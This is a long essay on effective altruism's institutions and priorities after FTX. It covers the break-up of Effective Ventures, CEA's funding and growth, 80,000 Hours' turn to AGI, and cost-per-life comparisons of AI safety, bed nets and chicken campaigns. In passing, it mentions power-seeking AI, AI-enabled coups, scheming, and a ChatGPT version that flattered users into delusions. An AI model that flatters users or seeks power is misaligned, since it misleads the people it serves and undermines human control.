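EV UK bought Wytham Abbey in 2022. It tried to sell the house for what it had paid, then cut the price on the advice of valuers and accepted £6 million. The charity recorded an £8.6 million loss in the house's value in its accounts for the year to June 2025, more than half of what it spent on grants that year.

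CEA's status is the hardest to establish. It announced early in 2024 that it would leave EV, and two years later the Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) described itself as the last project left there. Asked why it still planned to leave when no other projects remained, CEA replied that EV's structure requires a chief executive in each country, while its new structure would need only one. In late July 2026 EV UK was still on the register, as the Charity Commission's *Charity overview Effective Ventures Foundation* shows, and in early August EV's website still listed CEA as one of EV's projects. Neither source proves that CEA was still part of EV, because a charity can stay on the register after its last project leaves and web pages can be out of date. CEA may have become independent by the end of 2026, but there is no public confirmation of this. EV's trustees expect to wind up the British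 charity once all its projects have left.

Independent organisations can still share directors and donors. One of EV UK's three trustees, Eli Rose, is a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, the main funder. When 80,000 Hours announced the board of its new operating company, the members included another employee of that funder and Anna Weldon, CEA's chief operating officer. The break-up protects each organisation from the others' debts and lawsuits, but it does much less to spread influence among more people. Several of the organisations would still suffer if the same funder withdrew its support.

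### What CEA does and who pays for it

CEA runs conferences, a forum, a newsletter, online courses and the movement's main website, and it pays some of the organisers of its local groups. Its community health team advises people on handling conflict and misconduct. CEA also became a grantmaker when it took over EA Funds, which has separate funds for animal welfare, global health, the long-term future and the movement's own infrastructure. The animal fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined, while the others mostly kept up a low level of activity until CEA could hire people to lead them.

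CEA's spending rose from $6.9 million in 2021 to $25.1 million in 2023, while its staff grew only from 24 to 34. In 2024 it cut spending by $5.9 million, or 24 percent, mostly by spending less on events, and hired more people. It spent $21.8 million in 2025, or $20.5 million without EA Funds and the Oxford office building, both of which it took over that year. The later figures imply that CEA spent about $20.4 million in 2024, a fall of about a fifth from 2023 rather than 24 percent, so it may have changed what it counts. By the end of 2025 it had 66 staff, including 13 who had transferred from EV's operations team and EA Funds.

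Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long been the most important backer of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In its 2025–26 strategy, CEA admitted that it was among the organisations that had never learned to raise money because they could always go to Open Philanthropy or FTX, and it called dependence on a single donor a huge risk to the community. EV UK's trustees reported in 2025 that Open Philanthropy provided most of the charity's funding. By then CEA and EA Funds were the main projects left, although the accounts also cover nine months of 80,000 Hours. Longview has also made grants to CEA.

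The wider movement has also relied on Open Philanthropy. By a rough estimate, donors spent $300–350 million on building effective altruism between 2012 and mid-2023. Of the $290 million that can be traced, Open Philanthropy supplied about 63 percent and the FTX Future Fund about 15 percent.

Coefficient Giving funds CEA partly because it wants to reduce catastrophic risks. In 2024 it gave EV UK $460,000 towards the cost of CEA's departure and made a parallel grant to EV US. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs EVF UK May 2024* (2024) places this money in its programme for building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks, which is also Rose's field. CEA promotes EA's way of reasoning across several causes, so its main funder has a reason to favour some of its work. The funder does not seem to have insisted on that preference. When CEA was looking for a new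 chief executive, its board was open to other directions, and Robinson, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, decided against turning CEA into an AI organisation.

### Is the movement growing again?

CEA groups the people who use its programmes into tiers by how deeply they are involved. It thinks of the tiers as a funnel, with many lightly involved people at the top and fewer heavily involved people at the bottom. It treats numbers near the top as a sign of potential impact and numbers near the bottom as better evidence of impact already achieved. Because the tiers count programme users rather than effective altruists, someone who gives a tenth of her income to GiveWell's charities but never reads the newsletter or goes to an event would not appear in any of them.

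Engagement fell moderately in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 every tier grew by 20 to 25 percent, against targets of 7.5 to 10 percent. A 20 percent rise would reverse a fall of about 17 percent, so the programmes may have regained most or all of the engagement they lost. CEA's provisional data also suggested that the community was larger in 2025 than in 2021, though possibly smaller than at its 2022 peak.

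Some of the growth came from CEA offering more. It went from three EA Summits to nine, started a four-day course for people changing career and took over a board that lists opportunities. These may have reached people already involved in EA as well as newcomers. CEA measured its own performance and compared it with a weak year, but it achieved this growth with almost no increase in like-for-like spending, which is good evidence that people had not permanently turned away from EA after FTX. CEA aimed for growth of 10 to 15 percent in 2026 because it wanted to spend the year preparing for faster growth from 2027.

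### Stewardship without authority

CEA calls its role "stewardship", which it defines as taking responsibility for jobs that might otherwise not get done, such as attracting newcomers, improving EA's reputation and finding more donors. Robinson distinguishes this from ownership, since CEA cannot make decisions that everyone else has to follow. He also says CEA exists to serve the world and not the EA community, so it will sometimes do things that members dislike.

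CEA's decision in 2024 to rebuild its staff and finances before trying to grow the community shows how much power it still has. Members had no vote on the decision and didn't have to follow it, but CEA ran the main conferences and supported the local groups, so its choice helped determine how many people came across EA that year. The decision cannot explain all of the decline, which had begun in 2023, after FTX collapsed. Anyone who disagreed could start a rival programme, which CEA says it would welcome, but the obvious source of money was CEA's own main funder.

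CEA had no such control over 80,000 Hours, and sharing a legal parent had not given it a say in that organisation's strategy. While CEA was committing itself to several causes, 80,000 Hours narrowed its main focus to helping people work on a safe transition to AGI, as it reported in its review of 2023 to mid-2025. According to EV's accounts, 80,000 Hours had updated its strategy in response to recent technology before it left, so the change seems to have begun while it and CEA were still projects of the same charity. Weldon now sits on the board of 80,000 Hours, but her duty as a director is to that company.

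Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told Agence France-Presse that it is good for the movement to have no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". CEA can include global health and animal welfare in its conferences and support them through its funds, but it cannot decide which careers 80,000 Hours recommends to conference attendees.

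## The case for concentrating on AI

80,000 Hours steers people towards AI because it thinks the dangers of advanced AI are the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". Its current strategy singles out AI systems that seek power for themselves, small groups that use AI to seize power, and biological weapons that AI makes easier to build (80,000 Hours, 2026). It thinks AI that can do most economically valuable thinking will probably exist by 2040 and could come much sooner. Such systems could change the world faster than people can prepare for, and the change could end in extinction or in a future that humanity no longer controls. It also thinks the problem is neglected and that people can still influence it while governments are writing the laws that will apply.

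Someone could accept all of that and still give to malaria charities, where the evidence is much stronger. Effective altruists compare the two causes using expected value, which multiplies how good an outcome would be by the probability of achieving it.

### The arithmetic

Suppose donors spend $1 billion on AI safety and this lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.01 of a percentage point, say from 10 percent to 9.99 percent. That is a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving about 8 billion people, so the expected number of lives saved is 800,000, at $1,250 each. GiveWell estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, saves a life for $5,500. At that price $1 billion would save about 180,000 people, less than a quarter as many.

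That calculation counts only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born. If a donor thinks those generations together matter ten times as much as the present one, preventing extinction is worth 88 billion lives and the cost per life falls to about $110. The table repeats the calculation for less effective spending and for a donor who gives the future a hundred times the weight of the present.

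| Chance that $1 billion prevents extinction | Cost per life, counting only people alive today | Future counts 10 times as much as the present | Future counts 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,250 | $110 | $12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $12,500 | $1,100 | $120 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $125,000 | $11,000 | $1,200 |

Bed nets save more lives per dollar wherever AI safety costs more than $5,500 per life saved. A donor who cares only about people alive today should prefer AI safety if $1 billion cuts the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 44,000. The table is slightly biased towards AI because it leaves out any descendants of children saved from malaria and counts lives instead of years of life. Bed nets mostly save small children, while extinction would kill people of every age, so counting years would make the nets look better.

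The number of people alive is not in dispute, so the result depends on the weight given to the future and on how much the money reduces the risk. Toby Ord estimates a 10 percent existential risk from AI over the next century, based on a 50 percent chance of human-level AGI by 2120 and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Machine learning researchers gave a median of 5 percent in a 2022 survey, and using that figure would double the cost per life. Ord's figure also includes catastrophes that people would survive, such as a permanent loss of control. If only one in ten of them killed everyone, the cost per present life would rise tenfold to $12,500, and bed nets would save more lives per dollar.

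The last input is the share of the risk that the money removes, which the example sets at one thousandth. Almost nothing supports that number. One participant in the forum discussion *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* objected to a cost of $125 to $1,250 per life for preventing existential risks, which came from a proposal for how much donors should be willing to pay. Such a proposal does not show that anyone can prevent the risks at that cost. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for public estimates of what AI safety charities achieve per dollar. The one regular comparison he could name had no concrete measure of impact and had stopped in 2021.

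Each additional dollar will also probably reduce risk by less than the one before. Another participant in the discussion, who had made a similar calculation in an 80,000 Hours newsletter, suggested that removing the first percentage point of risk might cost $10 billion and the second more than $100 billion. By the method used above, the cost per present life would rise from $125 to more than $1,250. The participant concluded that work on preventing extinction is a contender for top priority even if only present people count, and that a moderate concern for future generations is enough to make it the top priority.

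### A case that doesn't need the far future

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman, who had pressed Karnofsky about AI risk in 2007, and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing disasters even if future generations don't matter at all. They combine Ord's 10 percent for AI with 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war, which gives at least a 17 percent risk of a global catastrophe over a century, or about 1.85 percent per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and the world's population will stay below 9 billion until 2035. An American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is therefore about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

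They think the longtermist argument leads to policies voters would never accept. If losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on living people to reduce that risk by a minuscule amount. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for areas such as road safety, would justify spending much more than they do now without requiring such sacrifices.

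The economist Charles Jones (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* His starting point implies that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. In most of the scenarios he modelled, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified even when he gave no weight to future generations.

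These results show that governments spend too little, but they don't show that a donor should choose AI over malaria. Paying $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death values a life at $10 million, about 1,800 times what GiveWell says it costs to save one with bed nets. A project could easily pass the government's test and still do less good per dollar than the nets. Critics made a similar point to forum commenters who wrote that nobody needs philosophy to want to avoid being killed by AI. They agreed that preventing extinction was valuable, but asked whether the next dollar would do more good there than if spent on poor people's health or farmed animals.

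### Short timelines

The calculations above ignore when the catastrophe would happen. If AI caused extinction in 2100, most people alive today would already have died of something else, so preventing it would save few of them. According to *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, anyone who counts only people alive now should therefore be especially sensitive to near-term risks. "Short timelines", the expectation that AGI will arrive soon, thus strengthen the case for prioritizing AI risk among people who are not persuaded by longtermism.

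80,000 Hours also argues that people can influence AGI more easily before governments and companies settle the laws and norms around it, and that this period may be brief. Donors will still be able to buy malaria nets in 2035, though too late for the children who die before then, but work on controlling AGI may be worth little once AGI exists.

Short timelines also leave less time for the work to produce results. MacAskill gives the example of a 20-year-old student who needs three years to start contributing to AI safety. A student who began in 2025 would contribute from 2028, leaving only a few years before AGI if it arrives when MacAskill expects and almost none if it arrives sooner. He also doubts that donors and workers have the most influence if AGI comes very soon, since events would be chaotic and they would be "flying blind". In 2023, 80,000 Hours revived a service that finds candidates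 for employers, partly because short timelines made programmes with quick results look more valuable.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have also moved back and forth. Longterm Wiki's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* summarises an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on how forecasters brought their dates forward sharply after OpenAI released its o1 and o3 reasoning models, then pushed them back as the models' limits became clear. A career lasts forty years, so a case that depends on AGI arriving by 2030 is a weak basis for choosing one. The more modest claim that AGI is likely by 2040 can remain plausible through several such changes.

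### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

Niel Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, announced on 20 March that the organisation he runs would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. His reasons were that AGI by 2030 had become plausible, that there was limited time to influence it, and that 80,000 Hours was well placed to help more people do so. AI already topped the organisation's list of problems, but its programmes had varied in how much attention they gave it.

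80,000 Hours kept its old articles and its career guide online but said it would do "little to no" research on careers unrelated to AI. Staff would judge new work by how much it helped make AI go better, which left room for some work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. The organisation would still list other jobs on its job board but set a higher bar for them. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that by mid-2025 it had published articles on AI-enabled power grabs and on humanity gradually losing influence, and was relying more on outside evaluators to find jobs in global health and animal welfare. A video about AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had drawn 5.1 million views, though views are a poor guide to how many people change careers, which is the organisation's aim.

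The announcement drew long replies on the movement's forum. One reader found the new direction valuable but wanted it under a new name, since no small project could soon replace a careers service that had built up trust over thirteen years. Arden Koehler, who leads the website team, replied in the 80,000 Hours discussion that a separate site was possible but would take time to find an audience. She also thought the existing site did not reflect how urgent its staff believed AI to be. She argued that an organisation that claims to follow the evidence to the most pressing problem should tell its readers which problem that is.

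A commenter who works in global health complained that the announcement barely acknowledged the people it would alienate. Bowerman apologised and replied that 80,000 Hours exists to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into EA. But in a 2024 survey of the movement, 59 percent of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, more than said so of anything else.

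Koehler accepted that the organisation's reputation would suffer if AI progressed slowly, and said she would still be glad to have stated its views honestly. A commenter, untanglerfish, proposed that 80,000 Hours publicly promise to return to its broader focus if investment in AI fell below a set amount or models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours had promised to look for signs that the strategy was failing but named no such thresholds. Without them, staff who have spent years on AI will have to judge whether the strategy has failed.

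Bowerman did not ask the rest of the movement to follow. He still thought some people trying to do the most good should work on other problems, and Koehler hoped the community would keep supporting several causes.

### MacAskill's "third way"

In October 2025 MacAskill described two attitudes he kept encountering. Some people, many of them working in AI safety, thought EA had done its job by spotting AI early and could now fade away. Others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He proposed that EA make "the transition to a post-AGI society" one of its central missions, while continuing its work on global health, animals, AI safety and pandemics.

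His list of new causes is much wider than technical safety. It includes:

- AI character, meaning how AI systems should behave and what values they should have.
- AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and what people would then owe them.
- Concentration of power, including coups that AI makes possible.
- The effect of AI on persuasion and public reasoning, and the government of outer space.

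MacAskill suggested that 30 percent or more of EA's teaching curriculum should cover causes outside the four established ones, and that about half of EA's online public debate might concern the transition to AGI. He wanted about 15 percent of people in the movement to work mainly on newer causes for now, and 30 percent or more later.

His main argument is the familiar one about neglectedness. Fellowships already train many people for technical safety, and some employers pay new researchers around $1 million a year, including equity. Hardly anyone has a comparable route into work on AI-enabled coups. He thinks these causes together matter at least as much as technical alignment and pandemics. He also thinks they would revive a movement that had become intellectually adrift, and that people from EA do especially valuable safety work.

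MacAskill said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI character matters because a few people in a handful of companies decide how their systems behave, and those systems may come to advise heads of state and do much of the world's work. Their designers need to decide what an AI should do when a group tries to seize power, or when engineers ask it to help align its successor. One version of ChatGPT had already shown a milder problem by flattering users so much that it encouraged their delusions.

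MacAskill admits that few organisations working on the new causes are ready to hire, as was the case for work on AI takeover around 2014. He also concedes that his main arguments will seem weak to someone who thinks an AI takeover very likely, because reducing that risk would then matter more than anything else. His proposal therefore assumes that humanity has a good chance of keeping control of AI but could still badly mishandle what follows. One commenter objected that EA could succeed by doing well at its existing causes, without a steady supply of new ideas. MacAskill replied that the right priorities were unlikely to stay the same through such rapid change.

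### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Pascal's mugging works on anyone who strictly follows expected value, which philosophers call fanaticism. A reader of the 80,000 Hours announcement who worked on AI argued that putting existential risk first might require fanaticism, and that a careers service for people with a general wish to do good should give weight to causes that don't require it.

The usual answer is that the chance of catastrophe isn't tiny. That is true, but a donor's choice also depends on how likely her gift is to prevent the catastrophe. In the table's most favourable row, $5,500 buys about a 1 in 2 billion chance of preventing extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that saves about four lives in expectation, while the same gift to the Against Malaria Foundation saves one on average. Some people will reasonably prefer the malaria nets.

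A better reply is that donors act together. A campaign that wins over a million voters may well decide an election, even though one vote almost never does, and people don't call its volunteers fanatical. If the whole field has a fair chance of preventing a disaster, each contributor can claim a share of that chance. This reply works if the field's chance is substantial, as it would be if tens of billions of dollars could reduce the risk by a percentage point. If the whole field has only a one in a million chance, and the argument relies on the size of the future to outweigh those odds, the objection stands.

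80,000 Hours says it does not take expected-value calculations literally and avoids breaking common-sense moral rules to maximise a total. Koehler thought the risks were high enough to put AI first without fanaticism, though doing so might require some concern for future beings. Her critic then said that AI was also his best guess for the top problem, but he still thought the doubt was serious enough that an organisation founded to serve many causes should not put nearly everything into one.

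### Help or harm

AI safety work could make things worse, whereas a malaria net might fail to save anyone but is very unlikely to spread malaria. A safety technique can make a model more useful and so more profitable, and safety researchers can end up strengthening the companies they join. The best-known example of work that raises this doubt is EA donors' early investment in Anthropic. One participant in the discussion of existential risk and future people thought it unclear whether past work on AI risk, apart from building up the field, had done more good than harm.

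This uncertainty about whether the spending helps or harms weakens the case more than a low chance of success does. Suppose the $1 billion has a 60 percent chance of cutting the risk by 0.01 of a percentage point and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut shrinks to 0.002 of a point, and the cost per present life saved rises from $1,250 to $6,250, slightly more than for malaria nets. At even odds, the expected benefit is zero. Counting future people does not solve the problem, because it multiplies the potential harm as well as the potential benefit.

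Defenders can reply that the odds differ from project to project. Protecting a company's models from theft, or studying how to prevent an AI-assisted coup, does little to make AI more capable. 80,000 Hours warns that people in some roles, including jobs at AI companies, can do a great deal of accidental harm, and that such roles call for a steady focus on doing good. But if people who worry about safety stay out, companies will go on building AI with fewer such employees. These replies support choosing carefully among AI safety projects, and they weaken any claim that a typical dollar spent on AI safety does more good than one spent on malaria nets.

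MacAskill's wider list has the same difficulty. He would like AI systems to have some concern for the good of society, rather than only follow orders. The case for purely obedient AI is that a system with no goals of its own might be less likely to seek power, and designers could treat any sign of scheming as proof that something had gone wrong. But a system trained to obey any order might pick up the traits of the kind of person who does that, or acquire worse goals later. MacAskill calls the case for obedient AI a great argument but isn't sure whether it works, and he thinks only experimental evidence can settle it.

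## The case for keeping global health and animal welfare

Some effective altruists think global health and animal welfare should still come first, because donors can see more of what their money does there. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) makes the weaker claim that the movement should teach people how to compare causes and then let them choose, and it expects AI to get the most attention. People often defend both positions, but Robinson, who runs CEA, holds only the second, and he now ranks AI well above other existential risks.

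### Results that donors can check

The benefits of bed nets are easier to measure than those of AI safety work, where a donor may never learn whether her gift did any good. Pooled results from randomised trials show that insecticide-treated nets cut deaths among young children by about 17 percent, and charities can visit homes to check whether families have hung them. The children are also already alive, so the donor doesn't have to decide how much to value people who may never be born.

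Trials can also show that a global health programme doesn't work. In 2017 GiveWell recommended No Lean Season, which lent poor farm workers in Bangladesh the money to travel and find work in the hungry months before the harvest. Early trials had found that families who got the money ate better. In a larger trial the loans did not lead more people to travel or raise incomes, and Evidence Action, the charity behind the programme, ended it in 2019. Researchers can test some AI safety work too, such as whether a method catches a model that lies, but a good result doesn't show donors how much the risk of catastrophe has fallen.

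Farmed-animal campaigns are harder to judge than bed nets. Campaigners press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and anyone can check whether a company has kept its promise. The Centre for Effective Altruism credits the movement with helping to free hundreds of millions of hens from cages. But the value of the campaigns depends on how much better a hen feels outside the cage, which no inspection can measure.

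### What $100,000 buys

GiveWell estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a life for every $5,500 it receives. At that rate, $100,000 would save about 18 people, mostly small children. If each gains 60 years of healthy life, the gift adds about 1,100 healthy years in total.

The best-known estimate for animal campaigns dates from 2019, when Saulius Šimčikas of Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, calculated that each dollar spent on corporate campaigns for chickens had improved conditions for 9 to 120 years of chicken life, with an average of 41. Those campaigns probably won over the easiest companies first. In 2023 Emily Oehlsen of Open Philanthropy estimated that further spending would achieve about a fifth of that average, or roughly 8 years per dollar.

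To compare 1,100 human years with 800,000 chicken years, a donor has to decide how much a chicken can suffer or feel pleasure. Rethink Priorities has estimated a "welfare range" for several species, meaning the distance between an animal's best and worst experiences, with a human's set at 1. Its middle estimate for chickens is 0.33, and it considers values from about 0.002 to 0.87 plausible. The table uses a guess that better conditions improve a chicken's life by a tenth of its range. It also counts a healthy human year as worth the whole human range, which favours the nets.

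| Chicken's welfare range (human = 1) | $100,000 to chicken campaigns, in healthy human years | $100,000 to bed nets, in healthy human years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 160 | 1,100 |
| 0.33 | 26,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.87 | 70,000 | 1,100 |

The campaigns could be worth a seventh as much as the nets or more than sixty times as much. At these costs, the campaigns do more good if a year of better conditions matters more to a chicken than half a day of healthy life matters to a person. Many people would say it does, and many others would find the comparison absurd. Oehlsen, whose organisation funded both causes, thought the value of further spending on animals and on people differed by less than a factor of ten.

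Global health and animal welfare are therefore hard to defend with the same argument. The argument from measurement favours bed nets over chicken welfare as well as over AI safety. A donor who supports chicken welfare because there are so many chickens, despite great uncertainty about what they feel, is reasoning much as AI safety donors do.

### Aid cuts and AI money

Governments made health work more neglected in 2025. The United States closed USAID, its main aid agency, and cancelled most of its programmes. Britain said it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027. A study in *The Lancet* that year projected about 14 million extra deaths by 2030 if the American cuts lasted. That estimate comes from a model and could be far off, but programmes that lost government funding now need other donors, and some of them save lives cheaply. Meanwhile, AI has been drawing money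 and staff. Because the movement favours neglected causes, both changes strengthen the case for health.

Private donors cannot fill the gap. The United States had been spending around $12 billion a year on health in poorer countries, while Coefficient Giving's total commitment to GiveWell reached $1 billion in July 2026, according to an Associated Press article published by WFTV. The cuts may also make some charities less effective. The Against Malaria Foundation, for example, buys nets but relies on partners, some of them government-funded, to pay for distributing them.

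Some of the money made in AI may go to health and animals. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, and Singer told the Associated Press that such wealth was a once-in-a-lifetime chance to act on extreme poverty. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, expects substantial new support for animal advocacy. Charities aren't relying on this money yet because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If large sums arrive, health will become less neglected and the argument based on aid cuts will weaken.

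### Splitting money among moral outlooks

A large funder can support several causes at once. In 2016 Karnofsky proposed that Open Philanthropy practise "worldview diversification", which means putting substantial money behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, even if one of them promises far more good than the rest. A worldview here is a set of moral and factual beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. One worldview might include the belief that animals matter a great deal.

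Suppose a funder with $100 million is 50 percent confident that people alive today should come first, 20 percent confident that animals should and 30 percent confident that future generations should. If it maximises expected value, it may give all the money to future generations, because the stakes are so much larger if that view is right. If it splits the money in proportion to its confidence, which is one simple way to diversify, it gives $50 million to people alive today, $20 million to animals and $30 million to future generations.

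Karnofsky had several reasons for diversifying. The first few million dollars spent on a cause usually fund its best opportunities. Working on several causes also gives staff knowledge that will be useful if the funder changes its mind. And if supporters of each outlook had to make a deal before learning which one would win the argument, they might well agree to share the money.

One problem with the method is that someone has to decide what counts as a separate outlook, and an outlook that the funder divides in two might get two shares. The split can also waste money by the funder's own standards. If the people choosing health grants care even moderately about chickens, they may think the next dollar would do more good in the animal budget, but they can't move it there.

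A foundation can divide its budget like this, but most people have only one career. A movement can still spread its members across causes.

### The principles-first policy

CEA's policy produces this kind of spread without setting any shares. Robinson (2024) announced the policy in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, six months after he became chief executive. CEA would promote four principles. Impartiality means helping those who need it most, whether or not they are nearby or similar to oneself. Scope sensitivity means caring more about a problem when it affects more individuals. A "scout mindset" means trying to find out what is true, not just defending what one already believes. Recognising trade-offs means accepting that money and time spent on one problem cannot go to another.

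Robinson thinks a movement with several causes helps people change their minds. In a 2019 survey, 42 percent of respondents put a different cause first from the one they had favoured when they joined, though the figure doesn't show whether mixing with supporters of other causes made them switch. Mixing also spreads practical knowledge. AI safety advocates have asked animal welfare campaigners how to win regulation and how to press companies into adopting rules voluntarily.

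Robinson also argues from his own career. A friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, and failed. Robinson thought the subject was a delusion of privileged men in the technology industry. He then joined Open Philanthropy, attracted by its search for the best ways to help and its work on global health. He came to take AI seriously after many hours of talking with people who shared his values, many of them vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the poor. His experience is a good reason for someone who cares only about AI to want a broad movement, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants the movement to keep its malaria experts.

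Robinson thought there should be both his approach and efforts to build up single causes, and he did not claim that his was much better. He also accepted that AI would probably keep getting the most attention. At the EA Global conferences of 2023, a third of the main-stage programme dealt with questions common to all causes, about 43 percent with existential risk, 14 percent with global health and 10 percent with animal welfare.

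### Who shapes the balance

Robinson attributed the tilt partly to the views of people who had thought hard about comparing causes, though he worried about creating an echo chamber. Funding was another reason. A commenter on his post quoted his view that it would probably be wrong to spend money meant for reducing catastrophic risks, which made up most of CEA's funding, on a conference purely about animal welfare.

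The same commenter passed on an analogy about an imaginary Centre for Medical Studies that gets about 80 percent of its money from people interested only in cardiology. It hires cardiologists, steers students towards cardiology and devotes a whole conference to the heart. The centre is free to do this, but it shouldn't call itself a centre for medicine in general. CEA does more for other causes than the imaginary centre does for other branches of medicine, since it also runs an animal welfare fund. The analogy is still fair about the name, because a newcomer can't know that the funder's interests helped to set the programme. Another commenter suggested that CEA tell newcomers early on about the practical reasons for its emphasis, and that nobody judge local organisers by which causes their members choose.

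Robinson would not match the programme to community surveys either. He sees the community as CEA's team rather than its customers. Critics replied that most of CEA's programmes work by serving members. One compared members to the parishioners of a church, who can expect it to serve them even though it has a higher purpose.

MacAskill worries about the opposite, that people can use a principles-first policy to protect old priorities. If CEA declines to say which problems matter most, newcomers may adopt the existing list, and it may be hard to add newer problems such as AI-enabled coups. The 2023 conference figures give this worry some support, because the three shares add up to 100 percent, so CEA's breakdown had no separate category for any newer cause. However, CEA does admit people with unusual causes to its conferences if they can argue for them.

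### What members outside AI say they have lost

The change has affected donors as well as people choosing careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) wrote in its 2025–26 strategy that many donors had felt undervalued in recent years. Giving had lost prestige in the movement, partly because FTX made money seem unlimited. CEA has tried to reverse this, and 203 people took a giving pledge at 11 of its conferences in 2024. Giving What We Can expects them to give $9.8 million over their lifetimes.

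A longer argument began on the movement's forum in 2026 after Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours who was starting a project to revive local EA communities, wrote that EA would soon be great again. He thought AI safety had become a profession that asked recruits to care about little besides the subject, and he wanted a movement in which people were expected to work out their own view of the world.

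One commenter who did not work on AI replied that people like them now got less out of the community than they had in 2022. At conferences, they spent their time describing their work to people who could rarely help and sometimes looked down on it. They also found it harder to make friends. Forethought had paid for dozens of doctoral students from many fields to spend a month together in Oxford, but that was before it turned to superintelligent AI. Funding for work outside AI had "dried up".

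Another participant disputed the claim about money. Coefficient Giving had added $175 million to the $100 million it already planned to give GiveWell for 2026. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had directed $25 million in 2022 and $140 million in 2024. The careers site Probably Good had listed 148 jobs in four days and labelled only ten as AI safety. The first commenter admitted overstating the point, but said that individuals could find far fewer fellowships, grants and awards than five years earlier. The other replied with a list of open programmes.

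Both may be right. Money for GiveWell's charities buys bed nets and medicine, and does little for a philosopher or economist who wants a grant. Robinson told Agence France-Presse that global health gets much more money than AI, even though AI safety gets the most emphasis. Someone working on health can therefore belong to the better-funded cause and still find that most people at a conference want to talk about AI.

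The commenter's main complaint was about how useful the community is to members outside AI. Many of them had built their careers on advice EA gave a decade earlier. They often agreed that AI was the most important issue but had no plans to start again. The commenter argued that a global health specialist with time for perhaps two conferences a year would learn more at a global health conference than at an EA one. Reardon replied that this had probably always been true. He thinks the community is most useful to people choosing a field, and after that it helps them stay motivated and informed. He conceded that the people running CEA and 80,000 Hours had mostly lost interest in views that do not put AI first.

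### When the world changes

The usual reply to these complaints is that priorities should change when circumstances do. MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026 that, since GPT-4, AI systems had begun doing tasks that lead towards automating AI research, sooner than most people expected. If he is right, a movement that kept its 2015 priorities would be ignoring its own method. The commenter who felt left out partly agreed, and thought an average student discovering EA today should work on AI, broadly defined to include biological risks and policy.

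Another participant disagreed even about the student, arguing that so many people now want jobs in AI safety that one more applicant adds little. The participant also thought AI deserves first place only if the danger falls within a certain range. If it is slight, nuclear war and pandemics deserve priority. If catastrophe is almost certain whatever anyone does, people might as well relieve suffering now. The range might be wide, but not wide enough to justify abandoning every other cause. The argument about near-certain catastrophe depends on extreme pessimism, which few people in the movement share, but the point about crowding follows directly from the neglectedness criterion.

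The reply applies to more than AI. Governments cut aid in the same year that 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus, so a movement that follows events had a reason to look again at health too. Reardon is sure that the best effective altruists would take up animal welfare the next day if the prospect of transformative AI disappeared. That may be optimistic, because by then many of them would have spent years building careers in AI and would face the same choice as the global health specialists who do not want to start again.

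## The case for separating AI safety from effective altruism

Some people who work on AI safety, including some who came to it through EA, want it to be a separate field. At Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, MacAskill often met people who think EA has served its purpose. They believe they have found the main problem of their time and no longer need EA's methods for comparing problems.

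The case for separation predates EA's scandals. In June 2022, five months before FTX collapsed, Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, urged EAs who recruited for work on existential risk to talk more about the risks and less about effective altruism and longtermism. People can conclude that AI is dangerous without settling what they owe to strangers or future generations. A security engineer who cares far more about her own children than about anyone else's can still stop thieves from copying a company's AI model. If she has to accept Singer's argument about the drowning child before she feels welcome, the field may lose her. It may also lose people whose religion or politics conflicts with EA, and who might have usefully challenged their colleagues' views on which dangers matter most.

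### What people associate with the label

Since 2022 the EA label has also reminded people of Bankman-Fried. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that a memo attacking EA, which circulated in the White House in September 2026, mentioned him. The article also quoted a Democratic donor with money in an AI company, who called effective altruists' beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous".

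A dispute at OpenAI also damaged the reputation of effective altruism. On 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him had close ties to EA. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had served as a trustee of Effective Ventures. Many people in the technology industry concluded that effective altruists had tried to take control of the company.

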